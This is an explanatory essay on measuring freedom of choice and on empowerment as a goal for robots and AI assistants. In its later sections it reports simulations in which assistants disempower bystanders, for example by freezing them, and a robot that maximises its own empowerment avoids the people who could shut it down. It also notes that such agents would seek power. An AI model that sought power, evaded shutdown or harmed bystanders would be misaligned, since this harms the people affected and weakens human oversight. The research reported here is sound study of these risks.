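Foster describes several ways to combine number and quality. One is to rank sets by their best option and use the count to break ties. Another is to call one set better only if it does at least as well on both measures, which leaves many pairs unranked, such as a set of a few excellent options and a set of many mediocre ones. A third is to average the two measures, but then adding the same option to both sets can reverse their ranking. Suppose *A* has three options and its best scores 7, while *B* has four and its best scores 5.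 *A* averages 5 and *B* 4.5, so *A* offers more freedom by this measure. If both gain a new option that scores 8, *A* rises to 6 and *B* to 6.5, so *B* now ranks higher.

We could also weight each option by its quality and add up the weights. This ranks the graduate first if good options weigh enough more than terrible ones. But near-copies of a good option then each count in full, so a second identical job offer would double her freedom.

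Peter Jones and Robert Sugden developed a different approach, which replaces a person's actual preferences with those a reasonable person might have in her position. An extra option matters if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else in the set. Economists use similar mathematics to measure the value of flexibility to someone unsure of her future tastes. Under this approach, a third method of execution adds no value if no reasonable person would pick it, but the fasting woman's kitchen has value because a reasonable person might want to eat. The approach's weakness is that somebody has to decide who is reasonable.

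### Counting options that are nearly the same

To count options, we first have to decide what makes two of them different. A red bus and a blue bus on the same route are two options if we describe them by colour, but one if we describe them by where they go. Describing options as finely as possible doesn't help, because everyone then has endless options, such as leaving home at eight o'clock or a second later.

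Suppose one prisoner has a lamp with 1,024 settings on its dial, so she can spend the evening in 1,024 ways, or 10 bits, all of them in her cell. A second prisoner has no dial, but her door is unlocked, so she can stay or walk free, which is 1 bit. Measuring in bits instead of counting options reduces the first prisoner's lead from 512 times to 10 times, but she still ranks higher. Marking twice as many settings on the dial would give her another bit.

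The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1979 that we cannot compare freedoms without judging how significant they are. Communist Albania had abolished religion but had few traffic lights, while Londoners could worship as they liked but had to stop at red lights every day. Someone who only counted the acts each state prevented might conclude that Albanians were freer, which Taylor thought absurd.

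Pattanaik and Xu rejected independence because of near-copies. Under their first axiom, {train} and {blue car} rank equally. If independence holds, they still rank equally after a red car is added to both, yet the red car seems to add much more for someone who had only the train than for someone who had only the blue car. Several later measures try to account for how much options differ.

Some measures are based on how far apart the options are. van Hees objects to them, using the example of political opinions on a scale from left to right. If only the distance between the extremes matters, people who may express only the two most extreme views have as much freedom of speech as people who may express every view. They also have more than people in a country that bans only the extreme right. Marlies Ahlert, who proposed one such measure, accepts the first result because she thinks the extremes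 matter most for free speech.

Pattanaik and Xu (2000) proposed instead to sort similar options into groups and count the groups. This deals with the two cars but ignores degrees of difference. If a blue train is dissimilar to both a red bus and a glass of red wine, then by this measure a person who has only the train gains as much freedom from adding the bus as from adding the wine.

A natural improvement is to say that a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the existing options. Van Hees shows that this leads to a contradiction if we measure distance to the nearest one. The options might be, for example, holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks.

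1. Someone who can go for one or four weeks gains equally from a two-week or a three-week option, since each is one week from its nearest neighbour. So {1, 2, 4} ∼ {1, 3, 4}.
2. Someone who can go for three or four weeks gains more from a one-week option than from a two-week option. So {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, and by transitivity {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
3. But someone who can go for two or four weeks gains equally from a one-week or a three-week option. So {1, 2, 4} ∼ {2, 3, 4}, which contradicts step 2.

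Measuring the distance to the furthest option instead leads to a similar impossibility if single options are all equal. Both impossibilities arise because the measure uses only the distance to one existing option.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe avoid this problem in their theory of diversity by starting from attributes. Each attribute *a* has a weight λₐ, and the diversity of a set *S* is the sum of the weights of all the attributes that at least one of its options has:

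*v*(*S*) = Σ λₐ, over every attribute *a* found in *S*

An attribute counts once, however many options share it. Suppose that being a car and being a train have a weight of 5 each, and being red and being blue have a weight of 1 each. A red car and a blue car together score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while a red car and an unpainted train score 5 + 5 + 1 = 11.

In the prisoners' case, suppose being confined and being at liberty each have a weight of 20, and each level of brightness has a weight of 0.01. The dial scores 20 + 10.24 = 30.24, and the unlocked door now scores higher, at 40. But a dial with 4,096 settings would score 60.96, more than the door, unless we reduce the weight of each setting as the settings become finer. The formula therefore works only if someone chooses the attributes and weighs them sensibly. It also measures only how different the options are, so a choice between hanging, burning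 and drowning could score highly even though all three are bad.

| Way of ranking | Are two good options better than three terrible ones? | Is a train and a red car better than two cars? | Is the unlocked door better than the dial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count, or bits | No | No | No |
| Best option only | Yes | Not if she likes the red car best | Yes, if she wants to leave |
| Sum of weights for quality | Yes, if the weights differ enough | Not if the blue car is as good as the train | Only if leaving weighs over 1,023 times as much as one setting |
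| Distance between extremes | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Number of dissimilar groups | Not if all three deaths are dissimilar | Yes | Yes, if all the settings count as similar |
| Weighted attributes | Not reliably | Yes | Yes, with suitable weights |

To get all three cases right, a measure has to account for both the quality of the options and how different they are. Whoever sets the weights then has to make the judgments that counting was supposed to avoid. Carter thinks we can account for variety without those judgments, partly because varied options tend to open up more further options, which a full count would include. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* argues that his theory cannot properly explain why variety adds to freedom. The lamp example supports this criticism, since the lamp has many settings even though they open up no further options.

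### Gustafsson's argument against final value

These measures might fail because freedom of choice is hard to measure, or because it has no final value to measure. Gustafsson (2020) argues for the second explanation in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. He sets out five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and shows that they conflict. In his example, a person can buy insurance, go without it, or get it free.

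1. Rational people may disagree about whether to buy insurance or skip it, so having both options is better than having only one: {buy, skip} ≻ {buy}.
2. Adding options that every rational person must rank below one already available does not make the freedom of choice any better. So {free, buy, skip} is no better than {free}. Sen's example is a second car just like the first but with a defective gearbox.
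3. Adding options never makes it worse, so {free, buy, skip} ≽ {buy, skip}.
4. A person with a single option has no choice, so {free} is no better than {buy}.
5. The ranking is transitive.

By the second and third conditions, {free} is exactly as good as {free, buy, skip}, which is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy}. So {free} is better than {buy}, which contradicts the fourth condition. Gustafsson concludes that we should reject the first condition, and with it the claim that freedom of choice has final value.

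A defender has to reject one of the others instead. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would reject the second, because he thinks determining facts about the world is good in itself. Someone who chooses from ten options also turns down nine, which someone who has only the best of them cannot do. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her take any lower salary she likes. She can now refuse many pay cuts, but it is hard to believe that this is good in itself.

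Jones and Sugden, who proved an earlier version of the theorem, thought the paradox arose from confusing the value of having options that would satisfy many reasonable preferences with the value of making significant choices. Free insurance satisfies more preferences than insurance that a person has to buy, even if she has no choice about either, so the first value conflicts with the fourth condition. Once free insurance is offered, there is nothing left to think about, so the second value conflicts with the third condition. Gustafsson answers that his conditions should hold for any overall value that combines the two. That seems to need more argument, because a sum of two values need not satisfy a condition that one of them violates. He could still say that getting a better outcome without a choice isn't freedom of choice, but then the disagreement is partly about what that term means.

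His argument is at least a good reason not to assume that choice is valuable for its own sake. It does not affect Carter's comparison with money, since options can be useful for unknown purposes even if they have no value in themselves.

### Options that burden their holder

Gustafsson's third condition, that extra options never make freedom of choice worse, resembles a common assumption about welfare. As Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* summarizes it, an extra option cannot leave anyone worse off, because a person who doesn't want it doesn't have to take it. In *Is more choice better than less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejects this because deciding takes time and effort, even for someone who ends up with what she would have had anyway. A person who has a choice is also responsible for how she uses it, and others can blame her for what she chooses.

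One of his cases concerns prenatal testing. Before such tests existed, having a child with Down's syndrome was something that happened to parents. Where parents can test for it and legally end the pregnancy, having the child becomes more a matter of choice, and they may have to justify their decision to relatives and strangers. Declining the test doesn't spare them this, because that is also a choice.

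A defender of options can reply that the parents have lost one option as well as gained others. They used to be able to have the child without having chosen its condition, and now they can't. This reply defines an option partly by its alternatives, as Sen's "refined" functionings do. It preserves the principle that adding options does no harm, but makes it much harder to apply. Almost any new option changes what it means to choose the old ones, so we could rarely be sure that an act had only added options.

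Dworkin claims only that more choice is not always better, and his cases don't establish that people generally have too much of it. Some of the burdens of choice can also be reduced. A patient who does not want to compare treatments can let her doctor decide, if she has that option too. She then avoids most of the effort but is still partly responsible, since she chose to leave the decision to the doctor.

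### Experiments on choice overload

Psychologists have tested whether large choices put people off or leave them less satisfied. In the best-known experiment, from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. Sixty per cent of passing customers stopped at the larger display, compared with 40 per cent at the smaller one. But of those who stopped, only 3 per cent bought jam after seeing the larger display, compared with 30 per cent after seeing the smaller one.

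The larger display may have attracted more people who were only curious, which would lower the share who bought. But this can't explain the whole difference, because about 12 per cent of everyone who walked past bought jam when there were 6 kinds, and under 2 per cent did when there were 24. In another of their experiments, students could write an optional essay for extra credit. Of those with 6 topics to choose from, 74 per cent wrote one, compared with 60 per cent of those with 30.

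Later results were mixed. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010). The average effect of having more options was practically zero (0.02 standard deviations), but results varied widely, and in some experiments more choice improved the outcome. The researchers could not identify conditions that reliably produced overload.

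Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) returned to that question with 99 results from about 7,200 participants. They found that large assortments are more likely to cause overload under four conditions:

- the task is hard, for example because time is short
- the options are difficult to compare, for example because none is clearly best
- people don't know what they want
- people have to make a choice and are not just browsing

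On this account, real effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. The account also fits the money argument fairly well, since a person who doesn't know what she wants has both the most reason to keep many options open and the most trouble choosing among them today.

This evidence supports Dworkin's modest claim, but not the view that people would be better off with less choice overall. Most of the experiments concern shopping and measure what happens within minutes or hours. A student who struggles to choose among many careers may still be glad, forty years later, to have had the choice. Any harm from long menus may also depend on how the options are arranged, since 24 jams are easier to choose from when a shop sorts them by fruit.

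Ronald Inglehart and colleagues (2008) analysed survey data from several dozen countries and concluded that the extent to which a society allows free choice has a major effect on happiness. The data are correlational, so part of the link may arise because happier people feel freer. The survey measured how much free choice and control people felt they had over their lives, rather than how many options they had. Someone with many products to choose from could still feel they had very little control.

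## Empowerment as control over future states

People can have many options and still have little control, if what happens next hardly depends on which option they take. Empowerment measures this control in bits. It comes from research on robots and simulated organisms, whose designers usually have to write a new measure of success for every machine and task. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single measure that would suit every machine and task. They observed that the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's money are all useful partly because they give the organism more options. Similarly, the number of moves open to a player in the board game Othello is a good guide to how well she is doing.

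Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measure how much difference an agent's actions can make to what it later observes, rather than simply counting the actions.

### From actions to observations

The model comes from communication theory. A sender transmits a signal, which noise may corrupt before it reaches a receiver. The *capacity* of the channel is the most information that can get through on average. In empowerment, the agent is both sender and receiver. Its actions are the signal, and what it senses a few steps later is the message received. If someone who saw only that observation could work out a good deal about what the agent had done, its actions made a difference.

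For an agent that takes *n* actions from time *t* onwards, empowerment is

*E*ₙ = max *I*(*A*; *S*), over all *p*(*a*)

- *A* is the sequence of actions, (*A*ₜ, *A*ₜ₊₁, …, *A*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁).
- *S* is what the agent senses at time *t* + *n*.
- *p*(*a*) is a way of choosing among the possible sequences at random, with some probability for each.
- *I*(*A*; *S*) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the observation carries, on average, about the actions.
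- "max" means that we use whichever *p*(*a*) makes the mutual information largest.

The mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the observation before we know what the agent did, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is what remains once we know. The uncertainty of a set of outcomes with probabilities *p* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

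Because of the "max" in its definition, empowerment depends on what an agent could do rather than what it actually does. A woman who stays home every evening is as empowered as she would be if she went out, as long as she could go out. Sen treats fasting in a similar way.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment: An Introduction* that the formula simplifies if every action has one certain result. *H*(*S* | *A*) is then zero, and empowerment is log₂ of the number of states that the agent can reach and tell apart.

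Suppose a woman is locked in a room that is a two-by-two grid of squares, and the door leads to a second room of the same size. At each step she can move one square in any of four directions or stay where she is. Over five steps she has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but they all end on one of four squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a helper unlocks the door, she can reach any of eight squares in five steps, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Measured over one step, her empowerment would rise only if she was already standing at the door.

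The formula also shows how much unreliability costs. Suppose a lift has two buttons, up and down. Each works nine times in ten, and the tenth time the lift goes the wrong way. If the passenger presses the buttons equally often, the lift is as likely to go up as down, so *H*(*S*) is 1 bit. Once we know which button she pressed, the remaining uncertainty is

*H*(*S* | *A*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

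Her empowerment is therefore about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, since favouring one button would only lower the figure. A fault that occurs one time in ten reduces her control by nearly half.

The loss of empowerment depends on how the buttons fail. If the lift stays still when a button fails, the passenger's empowerment is 0.9 bits, because whenever the lift moves, it goes in the direction she chose. A passenger who wants to go up does so nine times in ten in either lift.

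### Only what the agent can sense counts

Two outcomes count as different only if the agent can sense the difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same for someone who only looks at the page, but different for someone who also feels which hand moved. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. This ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it, directly or indirectly.

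In a companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent on an endless grid. The agent can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps, so five steps give it 61 cells, or 5.93 bits of empowerment. They then added a box and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether the agent could see it.

| | Agent sees the box | Agent does not see the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box cannot move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
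| Agent can push the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box slightly lowers the agent's empowerment nearby because it blocks some paths. A box that the agent can both push and see raises empowerment nearby, because the agent can bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can't see the box, being able to push it adds no empowerment. The same formula produced all these results, though it contains nothing specific to boxes.

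### Why an agent without a goal should keep control

Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes because it is better to be prepared, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't compared the lives they might lead with and without one.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, support this with a standard engineering problem, balancing a pole upright on a moving cart. A controller that always moved towards states with more empowerment kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. Upright would be a good starting position even if someone wanted the pole to end up fallen to the right, because letting an upright pole fall is much easier than raising a fallen one. A highly empowered state is therefore a reasonable first target for an agent that does not yet know its goal.

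This argument, like Carter's comparison of freedom with money, treats control only as a means, and it weakens as the agent learns more about its goal. Salge and colleagues warn against using empowerment to pursue a goal in a state with little empowerment, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there. For example, a helper who kept steering a person back to the railway junction would serve her badly if she wanted to spend a month in a remote hut.

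The measure also depends only on what can happen within its horizon. In a simulated maze, the cells with the most empowerment over ten steps were mostly those with the shortest average distance to all other cells, so a fairly local calculation gave information about the whole maze. Salge and colleagues say it is not known how generally this holds, and it can fail badly if something important lies just beyond the horizon. But if the horizon is so long that the agent can get from any cell of a hundred-cell maze to any other, every cell scores log₂ 100, and the measure gives no reason to prefer one to another.

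### Do organisms behave as if they maximised it?

Evolution works mainly through death and reproduction, which give an individual animal very little guidance about what to do next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggested in 2005 that animals would do better with an internal guide that responds at once and works in many situations. Salge and colleagues developed this into the *behavioural empowerment hypothesis*, the idea that evolved organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. The weak form of the hypothesis concerns only behaviour, while in the strong form organisms actually compute their empowerment. Salge and colleagues do not propose the strong form for living things, and the 2008 paper also describes it as unlikely.

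Salge and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive. Most of it comes from simulations in which empowerment leads to behaviour that looks sensible. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) also found signs that people doing a control task associate low empowerment with frustration and perform better when their empowerment is higher.

The hypothesis is hard to test because researchers can choose the horizon. A predator that chases its prey loses empowerment in the short term because it spends energy, but regains it if it eats and lives longer. *Keep Your Options Open* uses this example to argue that a long enough horizon can account for the pursuit of specific targets. That makes the theory more general, but a researcher could then lengthen the horizon to explain almost any behaviour that helps an animal survive. Even good evidence for the hypothesis would not show that empowerment is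 morally valuable, since evolution also gave animals drives that nobody thinks we should promote.

### Three kinds of empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

So far the agent has been increasing its own empowerment, but a helper has to consider someone else's. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) propose that robots consider both, instead of following laws written in ordinary language like those in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. They argue that robots cannot understand words such as "harm", and that people disagree about what these words mean. Understanding is less of an obstacle now, since language models handle such instructions far better than the robots of 2017 did. But people still disagree, and courts still have to decide what counts as harm.

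Salge and Polani replace each law with a channel whose capacity the robot tries to increase.

| Asimov's law | Channel in its place | Intended effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not injure a human or let one come to harm | From the human's actions to the human's senses | The robot protects her and keeps out of her way |
| Obey humans | From the human's actions to the robot's senses | The robot stays where she can influence it and responds predictably |
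| Protect yourself | From the robot's actions to the robot's senses | The robot avoids breaking down or getting stuck |

Death removes all control, so nobody has to tell the robot separately that death is bad. The robot also doesn't have to use its options. It may prefer to stand at the top of a cliff because it could jump from there, even if it never does, but it will move back a little if its footing is unreliable.

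In one simulation of human empowerment, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so that she can pass. The robot has a reason to do this only when she is close enough to the laser for it to affect her empowerment. The robot also has a reason to avoid standing right next to her, where it would be in her way.

Another simulation shows why the robot's own empowerment is not enough. The robot has a safety device that switches it off whenever a person comes too close. Its empowerment is zero inside that zone and low around it, so a robot that maximized only its own empowerment would keep away from people. Similarly, a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game avoided the human player's line of fire because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. Its designers reduced the problem by having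 it assume the player would not kill it.

The third channel, from the human's actions to the robot's senses, is supposed to keep the robot within reach. In one simulation, the robot copies a person's movements whenever it can see her. The channel's capacity is highest where the robot has a clear view of her but is outside the shutdown zone. She could learn to direct the robot by moving. In the dungeon game, a companion that maximized only its own empowerment would not follow the player into narrow corridors. It did follow once its designers added a channel from the companion's actions to the player's senses. Salge and Polani prefer the channel from the person to the robot, because a robot that increases its own influence on a person has a reason to take control away from her.

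These are demonstrations in small simulated worlds, and Salge and Polani do not claim to have a complete ethics for robots. They discuss several difficulties:

- The robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and of how the world will respond.
- It has to look far ahead to recognise acts that restrict people now but benefit them later, as environmental laws do, and the computation grows steeply with the horizon.
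- The choice of senses in the model determines which of the person's abilities the robot protects.
- The calculation fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so it leaves out how people and robots react to each other along the way.
- Nobody has a principled way to weigh the three quantities against one another.

Always ranking the human first would not solve the last problem. In one sequence from the dungeon game, the companion first saved itself from death, though this meant minor damage to the player, and then removed the threat to the player. That may well have been in the player's interest. Salge and Polani also imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let all the robots on earth be destroyed. Asimov's first law forbids the scratch. They suggest that considering the human's empowerment over a long enough horizon might be enough to settle such cases, because people without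 robots would later be able to do much less. This is a conjecture, and a robot that reasoned this way could justify quite serious injuries by their future benefits.

### Assistants that try to empower their users

Later researchers focused on the human's empowerment and tested it as a goal for assistants that don't know what their users want. Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, estimated it from random simulated futures. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made it easier to learn by using *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information given how a person actually behaves, rather than the maximum over all the ways they might behave. Both projects mostly used simple grid worlds and video games.

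Without the maximum, the measure depends on how a person is likely to act as well as on the options she has. If a woman is certain to stay at home, her actions carry no information, so her effective empowerment is zero whether or not somebody locks the door. This version therefore cannot distinguish a person who chooses not to eat from one who has no food.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that help people write code. Such assistants often start well and then write a long passage based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and then stop.

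Their method takes a finished program, cuts it off at a random point, and asks a language model how probable the next few words or symbols are, given the text so far. It then finds the longest continuation for which

−log₂ *p*(continuation | text so far) < *η*

and trains the assistant to write exactly that much. The number *η* sets how predictable the continuation must be. With *η* = 4, the whole continuation must have a probability above 1/16. A programmer who has typed the beginning of a standard loop, for example, would get the rest of the line, but the assistant would leave her to decide what the loop should do.

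Predictable text has low effective empowerment because it carries little information. If everyone can guess what the programmer will type next, typing it gives her very little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well do it. But unpredictable text can also have low effective empowerment. For example, a variable's name may be very hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

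Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on a programmer simulated by a language model. One small assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best result from any other training method or untrained model. They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with the new method, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

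| Result | Trained to empower | Untrained, short suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Judged more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78 per cent is 14 out of 18 people. If people had no real preference, a result at least this favourable to the new assistant would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.015). The difference in relevance could easily be chance (*p* = 0.240). The acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher in relative terms, or about two percentage points. But the new assistant made fewer suggestions, so each person accepted fewer from it, roughly 17 compared with 21 from the other. People also deleted less of what they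 accepted from it, but its suggestions were about half as long, so there was probably less to delete.

In its lay summary for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. This is a plausible explanation for the results, but the human study doesn't separate it from other explanations. The comparison assistant had no extra training, so people might have liked any assistant that had learned to make shorter suggestions. The new method did beat assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length, but those tests used a simulated programmer rather than people.

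The study shows that an assistant can be useful without asking people what they want or learning from their ratings. This is some evidence that empowerment works as a decision rule, at least for an hour of competitive programming, but much weaker evidence about its moral worth. People may have preferred the assistant because it annoyed them less, which a hedonist would also count as a benefit. People can also like an assistant that makes them less capable over time, or dislike one that makes them practise. Their preference is therefore compatible with control being valuable in itself, with control being valuable only as a means to pleasure, and with the programmers having gained little or no control.

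### When helping one person costs another

The programmers worked alone, so helping them could not disadvantage anyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how helping one person affects a bystander. Their simulated worlds are five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a target square, which moves whenever they get there. The assistant learns to help only the user, either by maximising her effective empowerment or by inferring her goal and helping her reach it.

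The researchers measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps and added it up over each run. They compared this total with the total when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
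| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two aims gave similar results when the assistant had a body and could only move boxes next to it, but very different results when it could do more. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated his movements as interference with her goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random and planned around him, so it had less reason to freeze him. Its greater reach may also have helped by letting it find ways to help the user without disadvantaging the bystander.

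Bystanders also lost control in other ways. In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's target and stayed there. In another, it built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so would not have benefited the user.

The last result depends heavily on the baseline. The assistant left the trapped bystander no worse off than if it had done nothing. It counts as disempowering him only because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have let him out. Under the paper's definition, any loss counts, however small, so one would expect rates near 50 per cent if the assistant's effects on bystanders were as often good as bad, but this could not explain the 96 per cent rate.

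One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in a further 110 layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander, a much higher share than in the main experiment. When the assistant maximised the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached her targets less often. Somebody has to decide how much of the user's success to give up for the bystander's control, and weighting their empowerment equally is only one option. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them could do.

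The simulated worlds are tiny, and the people in them never learn to respond to the assistant, so we can't infer from the percentages how often real assistants harm bystanders. The simulations do show that an assistant can reduce one person's control by increasing another's, without being instructed to do so. Ellis and colleagues also warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power in general.

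### What the measure leaves out

Other people can count as noise in an individual's empowerment score. If a woman's colleagues are unpredictable, she has less control over what she will observe, so her empowerment falls. A helper could in principle raise it by making her colleagues more obedient. Adding their empowerment to hers would count this as a loss to them, but it would not reflect the idea that people are entitled to surprise one another.

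Empowerment doesn't distinguish outcomes that matter from outcomes that don't. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv accept this, and give the example of an agent in a dark place that can produce a flash of light and see it. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the agent's eyes and its ability to flash, whether or not the flash was useful. This may be harmless in a measure of adaptation, but someone judging a helper would want to know whether the helper had unlocked a prisoner's door or given him a lamp with more settings.

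The restriction to what an agent can sense also has odd results when we apply it to people. Suppose a woman can send money to either of two distant hospitals and will never hear how it was used. Her choice may determine who lives, but if she observes the same thing either way, it adds nothing to her empowerment. If a friend offers to report back, her empowerment rises by up to one bit, although she can do no more for the patients than before. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had a good reason for the restriction, since a machine can calculate its empowerment only from information it has. An outside judge does not have that limit and could count effects that the agent never sees.

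The standard measure also doesn't account for mistakes. Suppose an engineer swaps the wiring of the two lift buttons, so that "up" always takes the passenger down. Every press has a certain and visible result, so her empowerment is a full bit, more than the 0.53 bits she had when the lift went the way she chose nine times in ten. She has full control if she knows about the wiring, but otherwise she ends up on the wrong floor every time. Correcting the labels would help her a great deal without changing her score. Heitzig and Potham's alternative, which measures what goals people can reach given how they really behave, is partly a response to this problem.

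## Measuring many people's power to reach their goals

Heitzig and Potham measure how many possible goals a person could reach, and how reliably, given how she would actually behave. So for the passenger who trusts the swapped lift buttons, neither floor counts as a goal she can reach until somebody corrects the labels.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a case in which this measure and empowerment rank a robot's two options in opposite order. The robot can connect a person either to seven switches unrelated to anything she might want, or to controls that let her reach any of four possible goals. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the useful controls about 3.7. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore connect the switches,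 leaving her unable to reach any of the goals.

Heitzig and Potham build their measure in levels. They start with a person's chance of reaching each possible goal and combine these chances into a measure of her power. They then combine everyone's power at one moment, and finally combine the results across moments and possible futures. At each level they set out axioms, which are conditions they think the measure should meet, and prove how far the axioms determine the formula.

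### The chance of reaching a goal

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the traveller is in the nearest town. The robot has a list of goals a person might have and a model of how she would act if she had each one. The model can include her mistakes, her habits and what she expects other people to do. The robot does not try to guess which goal is hers.

For a goal *g*, the score *C*(*g*) in the present state is

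- 1 if the goal already holds
- 0 if everything ends here and the goal does not hold
- otherwise, *γ*ₕ times the average score in the next state.

The discount factor *γ*ₕ is between 0 and 1, so *C* is the probability that she would reach the goal, reduced for delay. If *γ*ₕ is 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, and one she has an even chance of reaching in ten steps scores about 0.45. Heitzig and Potham call *C* a capability, but it differs from Sen's use of the term. Sen's capabilities are opportunities for things people have reason to value, whereas any set of states can be a goal in *C*.

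This formula is based on six axioms. For example, *C* may depend only on the probability of each course of events, and it must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. The axioms still allow many formulas, because the average can be taken on a stretched or compressed scale. Heitzig and Potham considered stricter axioms but found them hard to defend, so they took the simplest formula and called this a "pragmatic choice".

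Goals can also concern how something comes about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if each state records the events that led to it, then the goal "never enter the room" is a set of states like any other.

### One person's power

A person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*, over all her possible goals

The reliability parameter *ζ* (zeta) must be greater than 1. A larger *ζ* gives less weight to unreliable chances. The table ignores delay and uses *ζ* = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour.

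| The person's situation | Sum of squared chances | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses between two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Has two actions, each of which brings about a different goal 90% of the time | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.70 bits |
| Chooses between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 bits |
| Gets one of four outcomes at random, whatever she does | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 | −2 bits |

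If the two floors are the only goals, the second row describes both of the faulty lifts from the last section. Their empowerment was 0.53 and 0.9 bits, but both have a goal-attainment power of 0.70 bits, because passengers reach the floor they want as often in one lift as in the other.

The formula follows from seven axioms, in four steps.

1. The first four axioms imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal. It makes no difference which goal is which, a better chance of any goal means more power, goals with the same chance in two situations don't affect how the situations compare, and goals out of reach add nothing.
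2. Shifting some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. Each term must therefore grow faster and faster as the chance rises.
3. Discounting all the chances by the same factor must not change which of two situations gives more power. The terms must then be *C*^*ζ*, with *ζ* above 1.
4. The power from two independent sets of choices must add up, which requires the logarithm.

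The axiom in the second step is open to dispute. Suppose a woman could concentrate either on recovering from an illness, with a 60 per cent chance of success, or on keeping her farm, with a 40 per cent chance. If these chances changed to 90 and 10 per cent, her power would rise from −0.94 to −0.29 bits. Anyone who thinks it is especially bad to have almost no chance of reaching an important goal would consider the change a loss.

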